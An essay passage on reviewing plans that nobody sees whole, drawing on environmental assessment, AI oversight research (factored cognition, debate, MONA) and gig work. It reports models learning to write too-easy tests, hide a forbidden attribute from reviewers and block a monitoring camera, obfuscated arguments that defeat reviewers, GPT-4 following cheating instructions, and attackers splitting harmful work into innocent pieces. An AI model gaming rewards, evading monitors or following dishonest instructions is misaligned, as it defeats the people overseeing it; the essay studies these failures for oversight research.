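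Assessors then have to draw a boundary, and a wide one can hide damage as effectively as a narrow one. Clearing 100 acres removes 10% of a 1,000-acre wood but 0.1% of a county's 100,000 acres of forest. In the pipeline case, FERC left out one of the other projects because it was at least 25 miles away, although the same gas would flow through both. Animals, water and air each need a different boundary, so a single one will probably be wrong for most of them.

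The list of other projects is less reliable for future projects than for past ones, though only the future ones could still be affected by a decision. Developers may keep their plans confidential or not have any yet. Tennessee Gas could not have listed three later projects if it had not thought of them. If a restricted AI wrote out all the steps of its plan at the beginning, its reviewers would have an advantage because the list would already exist. If it gave one instruction at a time, they would be in the same position as FERC when it approved the first upgrade.

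Even a complete list is of little use without a threshold. Scientists can often say how much of a pollutant makes water unsafe to drink, but they have much more difficulty saying how many roads a bear population can tolerate, and they may find out only after the population has collapsed. Without a threshold, an assessor can correctly call each contribution minor. FERC did roughly this when it wrote that it did not expect the other pipelines to contribute significantly to cumulative impacts.

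The last step, making somebody responsible, is where the law has been weakest. An assessment of one project normally relies on information from the developer, who wants approval and has no control over anyone else's project. The agency that reviews it may be able to refuse that project but not change the others. Many people could have added up the losses in the marshes that Odum described, but none of them was in charge of the total.

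### What studies of the assessments found

Researchers have mostly evaluated cumulative assessments by reading the written reports. Cooper and Sheate (2002) examined 50 environmental statements from the United Kingdom and found that only about half mentioned cumulative effects. Fewer discussed them, and the discussions were generally brief and without figures. This suggests that assessors often skipped the analysis rather than trying it and failing.

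In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig (2006) reviewed about a decade of practice under a Canadian law that made cumulative effects assessments compulsory. They concluded that continuing them in the same way might do more harm than good. A weak assessment can give the impression that somebody has dealt with the whole problem, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

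They blamed some of the problems on practitioners' methods, including poor knowledge of ecological thresholds and inadequate treatment of future projects. They also objected to assessing cumulative effects as part of the approval of individual projects. A developer seeking approval for a mine wants to show that the mine is acceptable, whereas a cumulative assessment should start with the river or the herd and estimate how much it can withstand from everyone's activities combined. They recommended assessing whole regions instead, with scenarios for how each region might develop.

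Neither study measured whether places with better assessments ended up with healthier rivers or forests. This would be difficult to measure, because governments may assess most carefully where the environment is already in trouble. The case for regional assessment therefore rests more on the reasons project-by-project assessment fails than on a record of regional success. A regional body would also need the power to limit what local officials can approve, and Odum expected politicians to prefer deciding about one piece of land at a time.

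## Experiments in judging a whole from its parts

Boeing divided the 787 to suit production and Groves divided the bomb project to keep a secret, but some AI researchers have tried dividing questions in a way that helps people who each see only a part to judge the whole. They give each person a fragment of a question, combine the answers, and check whether the result is right. If this worked well enough, people could review a restricted AI's plan without any of them understanding all of it.

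### Programming in relay

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard intellectual task by breaking it into small sub-tasks that people can do without knowing the rest. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call a sub-task self-contained if a person can solve it without the broader context. A piece of a physics problem would be self-contained if someone could solve it without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. By contrast, members of a team usually know what they are working on.

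The idea appeals to AI researchers because they want to train systems on tasks that are too large for one person to check. Examples of what people do in ten years are almost impossible to collect. If ten-minute contributions could add up to ten years' work, researchers might need only examples of what people do in ten minutes, which are easy to collect.

The research organisation Ought (2018) tried this with volunteer programmers, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code. Each volunteer had ten minutes to read the puzzle and the notes and code so far, add something useful, and leave it all for the next volunteer. About a hundred volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in roughly 48 hours of work.

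A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these puzzles, so all 40 might have taken 13 to 60 hours. The relay therefore used about as much time as individuals might have spent solving all of the puzzles. The comparison is rough, since 15 of the puzzles received only a few turns and some players could not have solved them alone either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

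In the longest relay, a chain of 41 players, a mistake in one line of code went uncorrected to the end. Every later player could have read the line, but to recognise the mistake they had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which took more than ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full puzzle.

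The players who did the clear next steps were useful, but they could not have seen that the approach was wrong. Some of the better players wrote tests for each piece of code, as the 787's suppliers did for their parts, but such tests help only with faults that show up within a single piece.

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people tried to answer reading questions from an American school examination. Participants broke each question into a tree of smaller ones, usually with 90 seconds for each. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long. The group solved only a few of the questions, though Ought was confident that the group could have solved them reliably with more practice and time.

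### Arguments judged one step at a time

Reviewers only have to judge a plan, which may be easier to divide up than inventing one. Ought (2020) tested divided judging in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert.

An expert read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to undermine the case.

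Some judges saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. None of them saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the case contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
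|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The 69% accuracy is a modest success, since rejecting everything would have been right about 51% of the time. The figure is also biased upward, because the researchers saw the data before choosing, separately for each row, how to combine the judges' estimates and how high an estimate had to be to pass. Under two other reasonable settings, accuracy on the fullest cases was 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the results do not show whether adding subclaims helped.

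The settings in the table suit a cautious reviewer because they let through only one false claim in 25. But they also rejected more than half of the true claims, a loss that only an organisation with more plans than it needs, like Drexler's open agency, could easily tolerate.

Judges would reject true claims more often if the arguments were longer. Suppose that judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, independently. A true claim with four steps passes 81% of the time (0.95^4), and one with 50 steps passes 8% of the time. The judges could lower the standard for each step to compensate, but then more bad steps would pass too.

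False claims usually got through because something was missing from the evidence for them. In one case, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics was what excited him. He was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap. The opposing expert knew about it but could reply only with quotations, which can't show that a piece of evidence is absent.

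In another case, a review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like schoolchildren. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised from scattered details that they were adults, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression.

Ought proposed letting opponents explain their objections, training judges better and using larger trees with simpler steps. The first seems the most promising, because an expert who had seen the whole review spotted the problem with the Chinese film, but the experiment's rules kept that knowledge from the judges.

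### Summaries of books the judges had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI applied a similar division to a more ordinary task, training versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could not read a whole novel at once because it was limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The researchers also wanted to avoid paying people to read a whole book for every judgement, which would have cost more than 50 times as much.

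A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the researchers trained the model on these examples and choices. People compared each summary only with the text it summarised. At the higher levels, that text was a set of the model's own summaries, so people could judge the summary of an entire novel without reading the novel.

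For the final test, the researchers took 40 popular books published in 2020 and had two people read each one in full. These readers scored over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and over 15% of them 5 out of 7. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's were significantly worse on average. The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors from lower levels accumulated.

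Some errors came directly from dividing the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, but the model was given too little of the chapter to show this and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about detective stories, where a detail becomes important only later, and about feelings that build gradually. If a character's resentment appears in 30 small remarks, each one is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book's summary may leave out the resentment.

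This is the tyranny of small decisions in a novel. It is more troubling for plan-level review than the mistaken proposal, because it can happen without an error in any summary. An integrator who reads accurate reports from 30 contractors could likewise miss a danger that each contractor reasonably thought too minor to mention. Vaughan found a similar loss at NASA, where packages of charts shrank as they moved up through the tiers of review. One remedy would be to tell the people at the bottom what to keep reporting, such as remarks about resentment or purchases of a certain chemical, however minor each seems. This would work only if somebody already suspected the danger.

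The experiments on films and novels are limited as evidence about real plans. In both, the researchers knew how accurate the combined judgement was because somebody had read the whole text. When nobody can judge the whole plan, researchers can only test the accuracy of a divided review on smaller plans and hope that the result carries over.

Later language models can read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer need to divide a book for the model. But people still read at the same speed, and an AI that has read everything is useful to them as a reviewer only if they can tell whether to believe it. Much of the later research has therefore been about ways for people to test an AI's account without repeating its work.

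### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

One such method is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One AI gives an answer and defends it, and another attacks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a long piece of software. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that uses a shared library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that a different version is installed. The human judge now needs to check only which version is installed.

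In this approach, an expert who has seen everything chooses which fragment the judge should see. The film experiment allowed this only in the form of quotations. The approach works if the honest critic can find the flaw.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims. At least one claim is false, but neither debater can tell which. For example, engineers may be certain that a design for a perpetual motion machine cannot work and still be unable to find the mistake in a thousand-step calculation that purports to show it does.

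Random spot checks are reasonable protection against a careless planner but poor protection against a single well-hidden mistake. Suppose exactly one step of a 1,000-step plan is flawed and reviewers have time to check 50 steps chosen at random. They have a 5% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. If 20 of the steps were flawed, the same 50 checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time.

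The judge has no good rule for such a case. If a critic must identify the flaw to win, the false argument wins. If a critic can win just by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat every long argument, including the sound ones. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

Reviewers of a restricted AI's plan could face a similar problem even if the AI wasn't trying to mislead anyone. An AI that reasons in steps people find difficult could make a mistake in a long safety argument.

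### Prover–estimator debate

An earlier remedy for obfuscation required the debater to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For software, this would mean documenting every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible objection. Doing so would lose most of the labour savings that debate was supposed to provide.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the mistake. Their debate goes as follows:

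1. The *prover* gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the original form of debate, the critic chose which claim to challenge and lost if it chose wrongly. In this version, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

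In the example with one flawed step in 1,000, an estimator who doesn't know where the flaw is can call every step 99.9% likely to be true. A prover who doesn't know either cannot show that any of these estimates is noticeably wrong. The estimates are still consistent with the whole argument being false, since 1,000 chances of 0.1% add up to 1, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without identifying the flawed step.

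The main theorem has two halves. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any dishonest estimator. *Soundness* means that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who obfuscates, without much more computing power than the prover.

The main restriction is that a "suitable argument" must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims do not greatly affect whether the conclusion is true. An argument that needs all 1,000 steps to be true is unstable, because lowering each from 100% to 99.9% can take the conclusion from certain to false. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are sound, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The user can lose a good answer this way, but the protocol's protection against accepting bad answers does not depend on stability.

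Erring in this direction is sensible, but it could exclude a lot of engineering. The claim that a plant is safe because each of its 1,000 components will work is unstable. An argument from several separate protections, each sufficient on its own, would be much less sensitive to a small error in any estimate. Boeing's steel enclosure for the 787's battery was closer to the second kind. Having to win this sort of debate might push a planner towards designs with more of these protections, which would be a welcome side effect.

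The theorem also assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly, so a mistake that all the judges share, like the four-second reaction time on the 737 MAX, would go uncorrected. The questions must break down into simpler ones, and the main results cover questions whose answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check. Someone asking whether 500 components will interact badly may not know how to break the question down without leaving out the interaction that matters. The soundness guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is less reassuring for a large, unusual and irreversible plan.

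These results are mathematical and concern idealised debaters. Training might not lead real AI systems to the strategies the theorem describes, and the theorem does not show how many practical arguments are stable. Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have shown some positive signs for debate in general, but they do not settle these questions. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, which shows that even a fairly short argument by specialists can contain a flaw that takes time to find.

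### Approving each step in training

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to leave the AI with no reason to make a bad plan, whereas debate is meant to expose one.

Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A system may then learn to earn the reward in a way they never wanted, and this is hardest to notice when it takes several steps that each look innocent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for the action at step *t* includes all the reward that follows:

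*r*_*t* + *r*_(*t*+1) + *r*_(*t*+2) + …

An early action therefore gets credit for making a later trick possible. MONA cuts this link. The signal for step *t* is only

*r*_*t* + *a*_*t*,

where *a*_*t* is an overseer's rating of how useful the action is likely to be in the long run. The overseer looks ahead, but the AI gains nothing from what happens later. The overseer also has to give the rating without using the eventual result, or the later reward would find its way back into the signal.

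In the first test comparing ordinary training with MONA, a language model had to write tests for a program and then write a program that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer gives good tests 4 points and trivial ones 1, and that the program later earns an average of 5 points against good tests and 10 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests, which total 11 points to the good tests' 9. MONA favours good tests because it judges the first step only by the overseer's score.

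In the second test, a language model wrote about a loan application and then decided on the loan. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but a biased reward for the decision made nationality useful. Ordinary training taught the model to pass this information to itself in a disguised form. In the third test, an AI in a simple simulated grid pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted it to deliver one box, but ordinary training taught it to block the camera and deliver more. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three tests without requiring the overseers to detect it.

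Systems trained with MONA earned less of the reward that the others had learned to exploit, which is no loss, but they may also miss good strategies. An overseer would give a poor rating to a chess player who gave up her queen to win ten moves later if the overseer did not see the point. The AI can therefore surpass its overseer only as far as the overseer can recognise a good step when shown one. Two of the tests had only two steps and the third was a small grid, so they are weak evidence of how much performance would suffer on a real engineering plan.

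MONA protects against a planner that spreads a harmful scheme over steps that reviewers would approve individually. Such a planner gets no reward for the scheme, so training does not encourage it to learn one.

MONA does nothing to prevent harm that nobody intended. An overseer who considered each decision separately would give good ratings to the valve and the pump that are dangerous only in a blackout, and to each of the ten permits to pollute the river. MONA may even remove a source of learning. If a pipe burst in a simulation, ordinary training would discourage both of the earlier choices that led to it. Under MONA, those choices would become less likely only after the overseer had understood the accident and changed the ratings. The overseer therefore still needs a review of the whole plan, which MONA does not provide.

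### People who oversee AI agents

The judges in these experiments had small, carefully prepared tasks. People who oversee *AI agents*, systems that take a goal, make a plan and carry it out with software tools, usually have to prepare the task themselves. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied what this preparation involves in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research work.

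In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast they moved when the light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so the scientists at first counted it as a success. When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. With another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer, and checking the result alone would not have revealed this in advance.

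In a second task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The work passed between two programming languages, one of which numbers the first video frame 0 and the other 1. If the agent forgot this, every label was off by one frame, but the code still ran and the graph looked plausible. Each program was correct by itself, and the error arose only when data passed between them. This error was much harder to see than the gaps between Boeing's fuselage sections, which also arose where separate parts met.

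The lead researcher had a good way to catch some errors of this sort. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so he plotted both and checked that the lines rose and fell in opposite phase. If they didn't, something had gone wrong in an earlier step. He could do this because he knew how flies walk. The check took little effort and covered many steps at once, although it would not have caught the one-frame shift.

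Reading everything an agent did is rarely a practical alternative. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two of the U.S. cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person could have looked up the answer faster than they could audit that conversation. The record of a plan that takes months could be far too long for anyone to read.

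More detailed instructions help the agent, but they shift work to the person who writes them. The biologists argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. The agent made its own assumptions when it had little guidance, but by the time the scientists had written very detailed guidance, they had practically solved the problem themselves.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly enough what it is doing and have real control over it. They find that builders tend to provide buttons for stopping or approving the agent but neglect to help users understand the system and see what it is doing. "A pause button does not help," they write, unless the user can tell when to press it. Their evidence comes from close observation of a few settings, so it cannot show how often agents fail in these ways, but it does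 show that competent scientists working on problems in their own field could accept a result that the agent had reached by the wrong method.

Long supervision may also wear people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and have assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who seldom do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it, as Hart-Smith feared would happen to engineers whose company had stopped making things.

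This position paper draws together other people's research and reports no new experiment, and some of that research concerns older kinds of automation or students writing essays. Its remedies are still reasonable for a long project: deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of the people on watch, and regular practice at doing the work without the AI. They would slow the project, and a firm that bought the AI to save time may be reluctant to use them.

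*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that divides the oversight itself into separate layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports while developers look for patterns across thousands of them and a compliance officer makes sure that the hospital follows the rules. The developers could then notice some aggregate effects, such as a slow decline in quality, that no radiologist would see in a single scan.

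The framework has not yet been shown to work in practice, and dividing oversight can fragment it as easily as dividing any other work. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight does not arise by itself and that an organisation must assign each task to someone. In one of their examples, the compliance officer's task includes monitoring communication between front-line operators and developers. An official with a similar task at the DTI might have connected the Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters orders.

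## Workers hired for single tasks

Walter Somers could become suspicious of the supergun order because the company had drawings, a customer to question and a specification that changed. A person who labels a few photographs on a website has none of these. Workers hired for a single task rarely deal with a customer long enough to notice a pattern, and nobody has to tell them how the project turned out. They can refuse more easily than almost anyone else who carries out part of a plan, because they can leave the task alone, but the customer can just as easily offer it to somebody else.

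Workers hired for a single task may fail to act as a check because they don't know what the task is for, or because they do so little that the outcome seems to be someone else's responsibility, as in the problem of many hands. Telling workers the purpose would solve the first problem, but it might not affect someone who knows the purpose and feels that drawing boxes on a photograph hardly counts.

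### Image labels for Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme to build software that would help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google joined the project and in October 2017 sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a company that divides large jobs into tiny tasks for people around the world. The workers labelled buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. According to leaked documents, the aim was to let officials click on a building and see everything associated with it, including people and vehicles.

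Will Pleskow, an account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed its role and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Customers could choose to identify themselves, but most stayed anonymous. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing to Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

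Keeping the workers ignorant did not require a cover story. A former worker said that people were usually told the reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but not which company would receive the data. A reason like that would have been true of Maven too. Figure Eight offered similar tasks for driverless cars. An attentive worker might have reasoned that aerial images were unlikely to be for cars, but they could still have been for mapmakers or insurers.

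After Google's own employees learned about the project, several resigned and others demanded that the company give up warfare technology. Executives announced that they would not renew the contract after its first phase. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. This is weak evidence that they didn't mind, since those who had labelled the images may not have realised that the news was about them.

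It is also hard to say how much of the difference came from what each group knew. Google's engineers were expensive to replace and could easily find colleagues who shared their objections. Figure Eight's workers were contractors scattered across countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, in an industry where some sites paid as little as $1 an hour. If Figure Eight had told them everything, some would probably have declined the task, but they would have been much less likely than Google's engineers to end the contract.

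### Premise and its customers

Premise Data, a San Francisco company, pays people through a phone app to answer surveys and gather local information. In June 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had paid the company millions of dollars. According to Gizmodo's summary, Premise had proposed to defence agencies that gig workers in as many as 43 countries gather intelligence without knowing it.

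Premise (2021) objected to the word "unwitting". The company said it told workers from the start that it would pay them for data, own the data and market it. It said it rarely named the final customer because market researchers commonly withhold this to avoid bias. It also denied being a surveillance tool, saying its workers collected only public information and none about individuals.

The reply shows that workers had agreed to the sale of their data, but not that they knew what a particular task was for. Someone who photographs a clinic for an unnamed customer cannot tell whether an aid agency or an army wants the picture. The argument about bias is reasonable for opinion surveys, because people might answer an army differently from a coffee company. It is much weaker for photographs, which should look the same whoever is paying.

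Workers did sometimes stop a task by staying away, even though they had no authority to cancel it. When Premise was helping a United Nations agency assess damaged buildings in Yemen, nobody was completing the work. The company asked why, heard that the area was unsafe and halted the task. But these workers were responding to a danger to themselves that they could see on the spot. They would not have been able to see a danger that arose later, when somebody combined their photographs with other data.

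Workers can also face unexpected dangers. A later Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, describes how armed soldiers chased a worker in Ukraine away from a field beside a military checkpoint. Premise said it deleted the task as soon as it learned about the checkpoint. The task was to take photographs for Descartes Labs, a contractor that was testing how accurately its software interpreted satellite images, as part of a research project funded by the US Defense Department. The purpose was fairly innocuous, but a worker who didn't know it could not have explained it to the soldiers.

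IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that gig workers in Ukraine faced accusations of being Russian agents using Premise's app to help target strikes. Premise's chief executive, Maury Blackman, replied that the workers had gathered publicly accessible data and that the company disclosed that the data might be sold.

At least one of Premise's other customers may also have been unaware of the full range of its work. In April 2019 the company sued a former employee named Pompe. According to Poulson, who writes a newsletter on the subject, Premise alleged that Pompe had interfered with its Gates Foundation contract by telling the foundation about its covert military and intelligence work. These are only the company's allegations, but they suggest why people who know about a whole business may hesitate to tell anyone, and the gig workers had no such knowledge to pass on.

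### AI agents that hire people

In 2026 several websites began letting AI agents hire people for tasks software cannot do. The best known, RentAHuman, opened in February. People create profiles, and an agent can search them, post a task with a price and pay through the site's software interface.

Much of the early interest was in the novelty. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site probably a gimmick and described an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reported that the site claimed about 392,000 registered people within days, but that only a fraction had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to be paid. A $40 request to collect a package in San Francisco went undone for days. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, said real companies were using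 the site, but one of them turned out to be a company he worked for. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) described how its reporter earned nothing.

Two studies have since counted the listings, but neither can establish how many tasks people really did. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected 303 listings on 20 February. The site marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed that nobody had filled the position, so "completed" may often mean only that the customer closed the listing. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a larger audit, covered 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, of which customers had already cancelled 404. All but one of the 779 were on RentAHuman, and two rival sites were nearly empty.

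Reporters have confirmed a few. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, an article for El País, describes two:

| Place | Task | Pay | What the listing said about the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | Hold a sign in a square for two hours reading "An AI hired me for this job" | $70 | The sign itself made the point |
| Porto | Walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video | €9 | Nothing |

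The Budapest sign seems to have been at best partly true, because the artist Peter Weiler had the idea and offered the money. The Porto task could have been a prank, a work of art or a test of the website. Somebody still did it for the price of lunch. That is understandable for a harmless walk, but it also shows that a small payment can be enough to get a person to carry out an unexplained instruction.

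People rather than AI agents seem to post most of the tasks. In the May audit, 676 listings were labelled as coming from a human, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most listings. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), which summarises El País's reporting, mentions four registered workers, none of whom had received a task from an AI.

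The site's customer labels are unreliable, however. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, yet the site labelled all 99 customers "human". Workers therefore had no dependable way to tell whether a person or software was hiring them. The figure does not show that a third of customers were autonomous agents, because people can use those channels too.

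YeckehZaare found that 37% of listings required a photograph from workers as proof of the work and 31% required proof of identity, but the audit did not record how often customers explained what a task was for. Listings with an agent or bot label called for physical action more often than those with a human label (75% against 45%), but the agent and bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test.

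Workers who refused would hardly slow a customer down. In February the site reported 539,000 registered workers, while the 303 listings offered 12,049 places. That is about 45 workers per place, although many may never have intended to work. The median listing received 29 applications.

The website is better placed than any worker to review a plan, since it receives every listing that a customer posts there. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings as likely abuse with one false alarm. Such screening would be worthwhile, but it checks each listing separately. To judge what a customer's tasks would do together, the site would also have to know which listings came from the same customer. Even then, a customer could spread the tasks over several sites.

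Workers hired by an AI are not always ignorant of the plan. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave an agent called Luna less than $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. According to Blooloop, Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, and hired two people to run the shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to tell the two employees at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. The painters and employees could all see that they were working on a shop. Even a painter who didn't know that an AI had placed the order would know more about the whole plan than the walker in Porto.

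Andon Labs itself also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. The shop therefore tests an AI as a manager more than it tests what happens when only an AI knows the plan.

### Seeing the harm and doing only a part

These cases cannot show how many workers would have refused if they had known more, because the workers in all of them both knew little about the plan and had a small role in it. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s come closer to separating these two factors.

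In the standard version, a participant had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants could hear him protest. Of 40 participants, 26 went on to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, a second actor worked the switches while the participant did a secondary task that kept the test going. This time 37 of 40 continued to the end.

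Participants who did not press the switches themselves had the same evidence that a man was suffering as those who did, so ignorance does not explain why fewer of them refused. Milgram argued that a person who performs only one part of an action feels less responsible for its outcome. Other factors may also have contributed, since these participants watched another apparently ordinary person obey and may have doubted that their own refusal would stop the shocks.

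The example of other people mattered. In a further variation, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 real participants went to the end. Google's employees could see colleagues resign over Maven, but a worker who declines an online task normally does so alone, and the next person to read the listing doesn't know anyone objected.

Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, reported that the experimenter often departed from the script to press people who wanted to stop. In a 2020 reanalysis, Perry and colleagues found that participants who believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey to the end. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued more because they thought they were helping science than out of blind obedience. These criticisms weaken the claim that 65% of ordinary people would knowingly torture a stranger.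 They weaken the comparison between the two versions less, unless participants who left the switches to someone else were also more likely to doubt that the shocks were real.

Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the whole experiment. Jerry Burger repeated the standard version in a study published in 2009 but stopped at 150 volts, where the man first demands to be released. Of 40 participants, 28 were prepared to go on, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. This supports the standard result but does not test the subsidiary role. An Australian experiment from 1974 comes closest to testing that role. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann had some students give the shocks and others pass on the orders to give them. About 28% of those giving the shocks obeyed fully, against 54% of those passing on orders. Obedience was lower than at Yale, but again people went further when somebody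 else performed the final act.

If these results carry over to contractors, disclosure alone will leave some of them willing to help with a harmful plan. It might work better to tell each worker what the plan would do and how it depends on their part, so that the part no longer feels incidental.

### When the instruction is openly dishonest

Nils Köbis and colleagues tested a different kind of refusal in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. They used a game in which people can earn more by reporting a higher die roll than they got. Participants wrote instructions for an agent to report for them. Some agents were people and others were language models, including GPT-4.

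Almost all the agents followed honest instructions. When openly told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 40% of cases and GPT-4 in more than 90%. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, people complied in about 25% of cases and GPT-4 in about 60%. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat at the particular task made them less likely to follow dishonest instructions, but usually did not stop them entirely. Newer models may behave differently, so the human figures are likely to stay accurate for longer.

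The results are fairly encouraging. Most people refused to cheat for a stranger when they could see exactly what the stranger wanted, even though the lie would do little harm to anyone else. An online task resembles this game more than it resembles Milgram's laboratory, because no authority is in the room telling the worker to continue. But misreporting a die roll is a complete dishonest act, with nobody further along to blame, so the experiment does not show how many people would refuse to do one small, innocent-looking part of a fraud once somebody had explained it to them.

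Refusals also matter less if the customer can keep asking. Suppose a plan has ten openly dishonest steps, and 40% of people would agree to do any given one. If the customer can ask only one person per step, the chance that all ten agree is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4^10). If the customer can keep asking until someone agrees, each step takes an average of 2.5 people, so the whole plan takes an average of 25, of whom 15 refuse. Those refusals won't stop the plan unless someone who refused tells a person who can act, or the website's operator notices the refusals, as Premise did in Yemen.

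If AI agents each comply 90% of the time, the chance that the first ten all comply is about 35%. A company that replaced its contractors with such agents would avoid most of the refusals and the contractors' wages. Agents that see only part of a plan also face the same difficulty as human workers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the operators of an espionage campaign had given its model harmless-looking pieces of the work.
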